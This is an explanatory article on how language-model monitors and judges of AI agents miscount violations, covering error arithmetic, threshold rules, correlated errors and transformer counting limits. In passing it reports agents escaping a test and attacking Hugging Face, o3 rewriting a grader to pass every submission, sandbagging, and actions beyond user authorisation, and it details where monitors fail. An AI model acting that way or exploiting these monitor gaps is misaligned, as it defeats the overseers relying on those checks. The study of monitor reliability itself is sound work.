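# Counting and Aggregation Errors in Language Models Used as Monitors and Judges

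## What monitors and judges do, and which verdicts depend on a count

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on its own by running commands, opening files and calling other software. Agents produce more text than people can read, so the companies that run them have other language models read much of it. A *monitor* is a language model that reads an agent's record and flags actions that break a policy. A *judge* is a language model that grades an answer or an agent's run. Some of the questions they answer concern a single passage, such as whether a certain command deleted a customer's files. Many others concern a total, such as how many times the agent broke a rule, whether forty small payments together went over a limit, or what share of runs contained cheating. Combining findings from many places in a text into one answer is called *aggregation*, and a language model can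 get it wrong even when it understands every passage.

### What a monitor reads

The *transcript* is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. A tool call is a request to other software, such as to run a command, open a page or send an email, and the result is what the software returns. A *step* is one action by the agent, usually one tool call with its result. For example, a coding agent writes that a test fails because a file is missing, asks the terminal to list a folder, and gets sixty file names back. It then writes that it will restore the file from a backup and sends the command to do so. These are two steps. Most of the text comes from the terminal, and nearly all of it is routine. A long job has hundreds or thousands of such steps.

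Engineers measure the length of a transcript in *tokens*, the chunks of text that a language model processes; a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Coding agents' transcripts often run past 500,000 tokens, which in English prose would be about 375,000 words, or four novels. Some are far longer. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The outside investigators had, by Semafor's account, roughly 1,300 transcripts of single agent runs to go through, many of them with millions of tokens each. METR (2026), the nonprofit behind the investigation, wrote in its incident report that the scale forced it to delegate heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents". The bill for that reading came to about $400,000, as Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

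Longer transcripts also tend to contain more things to count. OpenAI noted in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a persistent agent has more chances to take an unwanted action.

A model's *context window* is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that it can take in at once. In a *single pass*, a monitor receives the whole transcript in one call and is asked for the verdict or the total. A model with a one-million-token window cannot read a three-million-token transcript in a single pass, and even when transcripts fit, monitors tend to miss more in longer ones.

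### How a flag reaches a person

Much of this reading happens in *offline* monitoring, which GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes. Monitors review actions that agents have already taken, and human reviewers then judge whether the flagged actions are worrying and decide on a response. The alternative is to intercept an action before it runs. Offline review is better suited to counting totals because the record is complete when the counting starts, but the harm may already have happened.

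A monitor's output usually passes through further automated stages before it reaches a human. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read the numbers inside a running model instead of its text), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Such stages can greatly reduce the number of transcripts left to review. When Anthropic searched its records for agents that had got out of their test environments, it scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, for closer review. The search ended with four models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In the routine process, only about 50 runs a week reached the Anthropic researchers who checked them by hand, as of August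 2026.

Each stage can lose real violations. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of them, a second filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers act on 90% of what they see. Then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so reviewers act on about 65% of the violations. GovAI's main complaint about the companies' reporting is that outsiders cannot do this calculation. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts its staff write to include the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do. It publishes how often the monitors flag these attacks, but not how many survive the later filters. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees only notice the obvious cases. The complaint seems right, and it matters more for a count than for an alarm. If an agent misbehaves ten times, one surviving flag is enough to set off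 the alarm, but each lost flag lowers the count by one.

Coverage matters in the same way. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitors read everything in one class of agent traffic and 0.02% of the traffic in a catch-all class. To estimate the total number of violations, someone has to divide each class's flag count by the share of traffic that the monitors read before adding the two together. This is one use for the first figure in GovAI's list of recommendations, the fraction of model outputs that a company monitors in each type of deployment.

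### Recall and false positives

*Recall* is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless steps that it flags. If a transcript has 1,000 steps, 20 of which are violations, a monitor that flags 16 of the violations and 49 of the 980 harmless steps has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Some researchers instead report *precision*, the share of flags that mark real violations. Here precision is 16 out of 65, or about 25%, so about three quarters of the monitor's flags are wrong even though its false positive rate is only 5%.

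All of these numbers mean something different when the unit is the whole transcript instead of the step, as it often is in published results. METR (2025) tested monitors on MALT, its collection of agent transcripts with human labels for misbehaviour. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught around 80% to 90% of the runs that contained misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same false positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all reward hacking (an agent cheating on its task to get a better score) and around 80% of sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). These are good results for deciding which runs deserve a second look, but they are weak evidence of how well a monitor counts within a run, because a monitor that notices one cheat out of twelve gets full credit for that run.

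### Seven kinds of verdict

How much aggregation a verdict requires depends on the question. In the table, yᵢ is 1 if step i breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, aᵢ is the amount the agent spent at step i, and Σ denotes the sum over all steps.

| Verdict | Everyday example | How the findings combine |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation at all | Did the agent ever email customer data outside the company? | Σyᵢ ≥ 1 |
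| At least k violations | Did it guess at a password three times or more? | Σyᵢ ≥ 3 |
| A sum over a limit | Did its refunds, each under $100, come to more than $1,000 today? | Σaᵢ > 1,000 |
| A rate | What share of its code changes did it submit without running the tests? | Σyᵢ ÷ number of code changes |
| The most frequent kind | Which rule did it break most often? | the largest of several counts |
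| A change over time | Did it skip tests more often in the last hour than in the first? | one rate minus another |
| An overall grade | How serious was its misbehaviour, from 0 to 7? | no fixed formula |

Finding one violation is enough to decide the verdict only when the question is whether there was any violation, and only when the answer is yes. To answer no, the monitor must have checked everything.

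The refund limit is a *cumulative rule*, one that several steps can break together even though the policy allows each step alone. A monitor that looks only for individual violations will correctly pass over every refund and miss the breach, so it has to collect the refunds themselves. Sheahan, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a similar case in conversation in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026). An assistant ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Each offer was harmless on its own. The judge flagged the pattern, but by then the user had asked the assistant to stop.

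For a rate, the monitor also has to find the harmless cases, because they go into the denominator. Rates can matter a great deal. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, and that the detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Counting a run that involved cheating as a success makes the model look more capable than counting it as a failure, so a mistake in detecting cheats directly affects the capability score.

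Judges produce the remaining kinds all the time. Sheahan's judges sorted the faults they found into clusters, and comparing frequencies showed that GPT-5's faults were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve conversational tone. The same judges rated each fault's severity from 0 to 7. More capable models came closer to the human experts' severity labels, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3, and o3 ahead of o1. When a judge grades the severity of a whole run, the grade may well depend on a count, since thirty rude replies are a more serious problem than one, but the judge doesn't report the count, so nobody can check it.

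How good a monitor has to be also depends on the verdict needed. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, because raising recall produces too many false alarms. But they call the same models extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is on average. The distinction is fair, provided that someone corrects the estimate for false alarms.

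### Finding, labelling, combining

For every verdict in the table, the monitor has to find the steps that bear on the question, label each one (for example, with whether a command broke the rule or how much a refund was), and combine the labels into an answer. A *step label* is the monitor's finding on one step, recorded before it combines the labels. A *ledger* is a structured list of the relevant facts from a transcript, which someone or something then uses to reach the verdict.

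A monitor can fail separately at finding violations, labelling them and counting them. Suppose three monitors read the same 400-step transcript, which contains twelve violations, and all three report nine. The first missed three violations in the middle of the text. The second found all twelve but accepted the agent's excuse for three. The third found and labelled all twelve but miscounted them. These errors look identical if each monitor makes a single pass and returns only the total, but they need almost entirely different fixes. For example, clearer policy wording may help the second monitor but won't help the third.

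Real monitors show the same unevenness. Labelling can be easy when the evidence is plain. OpenAI's o3, working on a programming-contest task, found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it. It edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass, and explained this in its written reasoning. Every model that Hall and Thompson used to review the logs labelled this as reward hacking, as did the human reviewers. Yet models can fail to find a harmful command with hundreds of thousands of tokens around it, even when they recognise the same command in a transcript that stops right after it.

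A monitor can also look at the right step and mislabel it. Hall and Thompson quote a warning from METR's Hugging Face investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The Next Web describes a run in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 kept writing that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was not. A monitor that took this reasoning at face value would label a real attack as a harmless exercise, and adding up the labels carefully afterwards would not correct the mistake.

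### What counts as one violation

The formulas in the table can't be applied until someone defines a single violation. For example, a coding agent might be told never to delete from the live customer database and never to switch off the firewall. At step 40 it sends a forbidden delete command, and the server refuses the connection. It sends the same command at step 41 and is refused again. At step 42 it sends the command a third time, and the command succeeds. It switches the firewall off at step 60 and back on at step 70.

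Counting every step at which the agent was in breach gives 13, from three delete commands and ten steps without a firewall. Counting forbidden commands gives 4. Counting episodes, or unbroken stretches of the same breach, gives 2. If the policy calls for human review at three violations, an accurate count leads to review when the unit is the step or the command, but not when it is the episode.

The best unit depends on the purpose of the count. The step is a sensible unit for measuring exposure, because the ten steps without a firewall are worse than one. Measuring what the agent is inclined to do favours counting commands, because a refused attempt tells us as much as a successful one. Episodes fit the workload of human reviewers, who will deal with the three delete commands together.

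Researchers make this choice even when they don't state it. Sheahan lists the eight repeated offers as one misalignment. MALT's monitoring results use the run as the unit. Semafor counted roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attacks, which METR investigated as a single incident. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for investigators to be able to run prompt-based classifiers (models given a written instruction to sort texts into categories) over a company's training data, partly to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. The answer could differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on whether investigators count each participating agent or the whole coordinated operation as one incident.

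So the monitor's instructions have to define what counts as one violation before the monitor reads anything, including whether failed attempts count, when a repeat becomes a new violation, and whether a lasting breach counts once or at every step. Under a workable rule for the agent above, the monitor would count each forbidden command, successful or not, but treat an immediate repeat on the same target as the same violation. It would count a lasting breach once, at the step that began it, and record separately how long it lasted. The count would then be 2, with a note that the firewall was down for ten steps.

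A count also needs a rule for duplicates. Agents often recap their work, so one deletion may appear in the tool call, a progress note and the closing summary, and a monitor can easily count it three times. Double counting can also happen across monitoring systems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and separate monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Both systems could flag the same bad change, and adding their flags together would count it twice.

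When the unit is in doubt, it is safer to record the smallest one. A reader can later merge labels for steps 40, 41 and 42 into an episode, but can't recover the steps from a report that gives only "two episodes". A rate also needs the same unit in its numerator and denominator. Three forbidden commands out of fifty delete commands is a rate of 6%, but dividing one episode by fifty commands doesn't give a meaningful rate.

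## How errors on single steps change the total

Even with a clear definition of a violation, a monitor will label some steps wrongly, and its mistakes shift the total by an amount that is easy to calculate. Take a transcript of N = 400 steps, of which V = 12 break the rule. The monitor has a recall of r = 0.90 and a false positive rate of f = 0.02 per step, and ordinary code adds up its flags, so the addition is perfect. On average the monitor flags 0.90 × 12 = 10.8 of the violations and 0.02 × 388 = 7.76 of the harmless steps:

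expected flags = rV + f(N − V) = 10.8 + 7.76 ≈ 18.6

This monitor finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, but its total is about 55% too high. Harmless steps are so numerous that even a small error rate on them adds many false flags.

Totals from single transcripts vary around 18.6. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, the variance is r(1 − r)V + f(1 − f)(N − V) ≈ 8.7, and the standard deviation is about 2.9. The monitor would then report 12 or fewer violations in only about one such transcript in eighty.

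Epidemiologists have long used the same formula for medical tests. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) write the share of people who test positive as the test's recall times the share who have the condition, plus its false positive rate times the share who don't. In their example, a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%.

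*The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* explains why such errors usually don't cancel out in a large sample. Errors in yes/no labels rarely average to zero, and the bias can be so large that a 95% confidence interval almost never contains the true value. More data narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias. A hundred transcripts like the one above contain 1,200 violations, but the monitor would report about 1,856, give or take 30.

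### Rules with a threshold

On a clean transcript of 400 steps, the monitor raises 8 false flags on average. The chance that it raises none is 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.0003, so if a single flag is enough to trigger the alarm, over 99.9% of clean transcripts will trigger it. Requiring ten flags lowers this to 28%. The table gives the chance of an alarm at several cut-offs, assuming independent errors.

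| Flags needed for an alarm | Clean transcript | 3 violations | 12 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 28% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 14 | 3% | 16% | 97% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 36% |

A cut-off of 14 flags works well for telling transcripts with a dozen violations from clean ones. But if the policy calls for action at three violations, no cut-off in the table works well, because one low enough to catch transcripts with three violations also catches most clean ones.

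Vets face the same problem when they test a herd animal by animal. Martin, Shoukri and Thorburn (1992), in *Evaluating the health status of herds based on tests applied to individuals*, pointed out that testing more animals raises the chance of at least one false positive. Van Dijk (2013), in *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols*, calculated this chance for bovine tuberculosis in Britain. At a false positive rate of about 2%, the average in the published literature, testing a disease-free herd of 117 cows would produce at least one false positive nine times in ten. At the government's estimate of 0.1%, it would do so one time in ten.

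False flags add up over a long transcript, as false positives do in a very large herd. At 4,000 steps the same monitor raises 80 false flags on a clean transcript, so a cut-off that suited 400 steps becomes useless. Ausvet's *Cluster-level sensitivity and specificity with variable cut-points* is a public calculator for herd tests that works out how often a cut-off rule like this detects a real problem.

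Real monitors can have false positive rates well below 2%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Still, if its errors were independent, a harmless session of 400 checked actions would have about an 80% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic therefore lets the agent carry on after a block, and stops it and brings in a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. At a rate of 0.4%, twenty independent false blocks in 400 actions would almost never happen.

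### Sums, rates, rankings and changes

Missed steps matter most when the true total is only slightly over the limit. Suppose an agent makes 40 refunds of $30, or $1,200, against a limit of $1,000. A monitor that finds 90% of them will report $1,080 on average, which is still a breach. But about one time in ten, it will miss seven or more refunds and report a total under the limit.

The monitor's errors inflate the violation rate just as they inflate the count. In the 400-step transcript, the true rate is 3%, and the monitor's figure is 4.6%.

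Errors can also change which rule appears to be broken most often, if the monitor labels some rules less accurately than others. Suppose that in 400 steps the agent broke rule A 12 times and rule B 6 times, and recall is 90% for both. If the false positive rate is 0.5% for A and 2% for B, the expected counts are 12.7 for A and 13.3 for B, so B appears to be broken more often.

Comparisons over time are more reliable, as long as the monitor's accuracy stays the same. The false positives then cancel, and the reported change in the rate is the true change multiplied by r − f, here 0.88. But if recall fell from 0.90 in the first half of a transcript to 0.60 in the second, the reported rate would fall from 4.6% to 3.7% with no change in the agent's behaviour. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same point about judges that compare two versions of a system. A judge that is equally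 accurate on both versions only rescales the difference, while unequal accuracy adds a distortion that more samples won't remove.

Human reviewers can produce this kind of false trend too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length.

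### How accurate each step label must be

The same calculation can also give the per-step accuracy that a rule requires. Suppose a rule may raise a false alarm on at most 5% of clean 400-step transcripts. If one flag is enough for an alarm, then (1 − f)⁴⁰⁰ must be at least 0.95, so f can be no higher than about 0.013%, or one false flag in 7,800 harmless steps. As a rule of thumb, the highest allowable f is the acceptable false alarm rate divided by the number of steps.

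A monitor can have much lower recall and still catch at least one violation when there are many. If misses are independent, a monitor with recall r catches at least one of V violations with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⱽ. To reach 95%, it needs a recall of 95% when there is one violation, but only 22% when there are twelve.

When the rule requires k flags, the monitor can raise more false flags without setting off the alarm. But if we ignore false flags, a transcript with exactly k violations sets off the alarm only if the monitor finds all of them, which has probability rᵏ.

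| Rule, over 400 steps | Highest tolerable f | Recall needed to catch a transcript that just breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 violation | 0.013% | 95% |
| At least 3 violations | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| At least 10 violations | 1.35% | 99.5% |

These limits on f protect only clean transcripts. A transcript with two violations needs one false flag to reach the limit of three, and at f = 0.2% that would happen more than half the time. Protecting these borderline transcripts requires a false positive rate nearly as low as the "any violation" rule does. Sending them to a person is often more sensible.

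An accurate count requires both high recall and a low false positive rate. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor in the example would report 11.8 violations on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Its report would be within two of the true count about 98% of the time.

### Totals that are right by accident

Now suppose the monitor's recall falls from 0.90 to 0.60. On average, it finds 7.2 violations instead of 10.8, still raises 7.76 false flags, and reports a total of 15.0. This is closer to the true count of 12 than the earlier total of 18.6, although about half the flags are false. At a recall of 0.35, the average total would be almost exactly 12, and nearly two thirds of the flags would be false.

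In practice, a large share of flags is often false. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from current agent monitors were on safe runs. False and real alarms often had similar scores, so a stricter cut-off could not reliably separate them.

Researchers who study *quantification*, the estimation of how many items belong to each class, are familiar with errors that cancel out. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that sorts 1,000 positive and 500 negative items. It misses 170 positives and wrongly accepts 170 negatives, so it is only 77% accurate but reports exactly 1,000 positives. If the mix changed to 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, the errors would no longer cancel, and the same classifier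 would report 755 positives.

The errors cancel only when the true share of violations equals f ÷ (f + 1 − r). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive this break-even point for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judge overcounts when the true share is below this point and undercounts when it is above. For the monitor with 90% recall, the break-even share is 16.7%, or 67 violations in 400 steps, so it will overcount on nearly any transcript in which violations are rare. With Anthropic's published error rates, the break-even share is 2.3%. At those rates, a session of 400 checked actions would produce about 11.5 blocks if 12 actions were dangerous, which is close to the true count, but about 3.3 blocks if only 2 were.

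A monitor's total that matches a human's on one transcript is weak evidence that the monitor works. Checking whether the monitor and the human flagged the same steps is a better test. Error rates measured on an audited sample can also be used to correct the total.

### Errors that repeat

The calculations so far mostly assume independent errors, which makes monitors look more reliable than they are. Agents repeat themselves, and a monitor that misreads a command once may well misread it every time. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, its classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something in the session for the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a codebase's shared history. If an agent force-pushed eight times after that request, the classifier could easily miss all eight, whereas with independent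 errors and a 17% miss rate we would expect it to miss one or two.

False flags can cluster too. Suppose all of a monitor's false flags fall on one harmless clean-up command, which it flags 80 times in one clean transcript out of ten and never in the others. The average is still 8 false flags per clean transcript, and f is still 0.02. But a rule of "any flag" now raises a false alarm on 10% of clean transcripts instead of nearly all of them, and a rule of "twenty or more" does so on 10% instead of 0.02%.

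If the errors on any two of a clean transcript's N steps have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of false flags is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors. At 400 steps, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about five times as large. *Cut-off Points for Aggregate Herd Testing in the Presence of Disease Clustering* (Donald, Gardner and Wiggins, 1994) accounts for correlation in herd tests with the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the error rate vary from herd to herd. Under that model, with ρ = 0.01, roughly one clean transcript in 20 would reach 20 flags, compared with one in 5,000 if the errors were independent.

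Running the monitor several times and averaging the totals doesn't correct the count, even when every error is independent, because the average settles at 18.6 instead of 12. Voting on each step separately works much better, at least in theory. If a step counts as a violation only when at least two of three runs flag it, and the runs make independent mistakes, recall rises to 97% and the false positive rate falls to 0.12%. The expected total is then 12.1. But if the monitor misreads the same command in all three runs, voting doesn't correct the mistake.

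Repeated runs tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times on each question and found that its errors correlated at 0.66 to 0.97, depending on the model. For the smallest judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to only 48.2%. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two older, small OpenAI models gave a minority verdict 13.6% of the time when asked the same question 50 times. Voting reduces this noise, but it only recovers the judge's usual verdict. One of the models preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions, and more votes would not remove that preference.

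Judges built on different models still share errors, so combining them helps less than combining independent judges would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to with the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate but shared more of their errors, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Adding weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised its equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, panels with more independent errors were not always more accurate, and on one of the two datasets the three frontier judges from different companies had the most accurate majority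 vote.

### Errors of addition

These errors all occur before the flagged steps are counted. A monitor that reports the total itself can also miscount, because of how language models process long texts. Suppose it flags 18.6 steps on average but leaves out a third of them when it counts. It will report about 12.4, which looks almost exactly right. Counting the flags in code would give 18.6, which is less accurate.

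The two kinds of error can be told apart if the monitor lists the steps it flagged as well as giving a total. It has made an addition error if the total differs from the length of the list, and a labelling error if the list differs from one made by a careful human using the same definition of a violation.

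## Why a language model miscounts in a single pass

A monitor that reports only a total after a single pass has to do the adding internally. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, neural networks that process the tokens of a text in parallel and have no built-in counter that goes up by one at each item. Unless the model writes out its working, it has to compute the total in a fixed number of processing steps, and the main operation in each step is an average.

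### Attention is a weighted average

A transformer represents each token as a *vector*, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. In every layer, *attention* updates each token's vector using a weighted average of the vectors for the tokens up to that point, with weights that add up to one. A small network called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then processes each vector separately. The model's next word depends on the last layer's vector for the final token, so if the model gives a total straight away, that total has to be readable from that one vector.

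An average doesn't show how many things went into it. A class with an average age of 12 could have ten pupils or thirty. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that an attention layer with no information about position has the same limitation. If a text is repeated in full, every count doubles, but the layer's output stays the same. For example, "delete" makes up two thirds of "delete delete read" whether the three words appear once or twice.

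Real models have information about position, so in principle they can estimate the length of the text and multiply it by the share, here 2/3 × 6 = 4. But both numbers then have to be precise. Twelve violations in 400 steps are 3% of the steps and thirteen are 3.25%, so an error of a quarter of a percentage point is enough to change the count. Averaging preserves the share, so in theory it should be easier for a model to judge what fraction of an agent's commands were deletions than to count the deletions.

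An exact count must also give every item the same weight, and *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tests for this by treating any unevenness as a departure from counting. In practice, the weights are often uneven. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* that individual *attention heads*, the separate averages that a layer computes side by side, favour items at some positions over others.

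### Room for a tally

An average can still preserve the count of every kind of token if each kind has its own position in the vector. If an agent's log contains only four different words, for example, we can compare two ways of representing them.

| Word | Four numbers per vector | Two numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|
| read | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| write | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| delete | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
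| send | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, −1) |

For the log "delete read delete write delete", with four numbers per vector, the average is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0). Multiplying it by the log's length, 5, gives a histogram of the log, (1, 1, 3, 0), and an MLP can read the number of deletes from the third entry. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can use this method to count exactly in text of any length, as long as the number of entries in its vectors, d, is at least the size of its vocabulary, m.

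With only two numbers per vector, the words have to share dimensions. The average times the length is now (−2, 1). Deletes point in the direction (−1, 0), but the component in that direction is only 2 because the single read cancels one of the three deletes. The logs "read delete" and "write send" both average to (0, 0), so the average alone doesn't distinguish them.

Choosing better vectors doesn't remove the problem. When the vocabulary size m is at least twice the vector length d, some texts make the histogram method wrong by at least a constant times √n, where n is the length of the text. If the text is 100 times longer, this lower bound on the worst-case error is 10 times larger. Real models have vocabularies well above the 2d threshold. Qwen3-8B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

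A transformer could instead count by matching. The word being counted, say "delete", puts all its attention on occurrences of the same word. If there are c of them, each gets a weight of 1/c, and an MLP turns 1/c back into c. This works even when the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of the vectors, but large counts produce fractions that are very close together. While 1/3 and 1/4 are easy to tell apart, 1/300 and 1/301 differ by about 0.00001 and round to the same value in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The width of the MLP also has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, so a network of fixed size can't count this way in texts of unlimited length.

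Finding how often the most frequent token occurs is harder, because the model has to tally every token at once. The proof relates this task to checking whether two long lists share an item. If neither list repeats an item, any item that occurs twice in the combined text must be on both. So a model that can tell a highest count of 1 from a highest count of 2 can also tell whether the lists overlap, which requires carrying a lot of information from one list to the other. In a one-layer transformer, all of that information has to pass through the averages at the final token. The number of entries in each vector, times the number of heads, times the bits per number, must therefore grow at least in proportion to m or n, whichever is smaller. A monitor faces a similar task when it has to say which rule an agent broke most often.

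Not all of this carries over to real models, which have dozens of layers. The limit for the most frequent token holds only for one layer, since deeper networks can pass information along through the vectors at every position. The √n error belongs to the histogram method, and a deeper network may count in some other way. For a network of any depth, Yehudai and colleagues prove that on some text with N copies of one token,

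counting error ≥ N/2 − K·R ÷ (m^(1/d) − 1)

R is the maximum length of a token's vector, and K limits how much the network can amplify a small difference in its input. The bound is too loose to predict where a particular model will fail. With Qwen3-8B's dimensions, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003, so K·R is multiplied by about 340, and K can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The right-hand side is then negative for any realistic text, so the bound rules nothing out.

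The experiments are better evidence that counting is hard to learn. The same researchers trained small transformers with 16 to 64 numbers per vector. As the vocabulary size grew beyond the count of numbers in each vector, the error rose towards that of guessing. Adding layers and heads delayed this but did not prevent it. Models trained on 50-token texts also failed on longer ones.

### Long runs and split words

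Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied long runs of the same token in *Transformers need glasses!*. Adding one item can change an average of ten items much more than an average of ten thousand. They prove that, if information about position fades with distance, a long enough sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated produce nearly identical final vectors. When the difference is too small for the number format to represent, the model has to give the same answer for both. They also describe *over-squashing*, in which so much information has to reach one final vector that the answer becomes insensitive to particular tokens.

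In one set of tests, researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a sequence of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. The model began to make mistakes at about 300 digits. When it had to count ones, its most common answer by far was 100. The researchers concluded that it was probably making a rough estimate.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, trace many errors to how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. For example, the first token of "strawberry" may be "str", and that token's vector need not encode that it contains an r. The researchers had GPT-4o mini count letters in random strings of 10 to 20 letters and write out its working. Its accuracy in counting the letter a was 45.7% when the letters ran together and 96.8% when punctuation forced each letter into its own token. For strings of 30 to 40 letters, accuracy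 fell to 2.0% and 56.1% respectively.

Tokenization matters much less when the items are larger than tokens. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of common words with lists of random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models tested were more accurate on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, perhaps because those items are more distinctive. A step in an agent's transcript is usually much longer than a word, so tokenization probably explains few of a monitor's miscounts.

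### Counts that don't reach the answer

In 2026, several studies looked inside models and often found an accurate count, although these explanations suggest that a model miscounts because it never forms one. The studies mainly use a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, with weights fitted to predict the true count.

Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven open models the same 1,300 prompts, each with a list of 3 to 15 items, and asked only for the number of items. They trained probes on a separate set of 520 lists. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled counts recovered it about 7% of the time.

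The wrong answers followed different patterns in different models. Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5% of lists of eleven, where it tended to answer twelve when wrong. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-sized numbers. The effect of halving and reversing the output of one late MLP also varied by model. This corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. Even in Qwen 32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

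In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) tested five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on lists such as "apple" written ten times. Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B always answered 14, although probes could read the correct count. In the three models that failed, an MLP about nine tenths of the way through the network overwrote the count with a fixed number. Putting commas between the words corrected two of the three. The two larger Qwen models counted ten apples correctly, but both gave the wrong answer when the fifth word was "banana". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found a similar pattern in letter counting, where early layers contained the correct count and later layers suppressed it.

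*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. In models of 0.4 to 14 billion parameters, the direction in which the vector changes as the count rises is nearly at right angles to the directions that make the model output a digit. Two random directions in such a large space are also nearly at right angles, so the angle alone is weak evidence. Retraining experiments on Qwen3-8B provide stronger evidence. Retraining only the part that outputs digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among digits, but accuracy was 0% when it could write anything. Small changes to the model's attention raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1%. The model already had the count information, but it required training to use that information in its output.

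This evidence is limited because a successful probe shows that researchers can extract a count, not that the model can use it. In a list where every item counts, the number of items is also the length of the list, so a probe could succeed by reading the length. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, it got none of the lists of 11 to 15 right, which is evidence against a general-purpose counter. These studies also used short lists and older or smaller open models, while companies may use much stronger models to read much longer transcripts.

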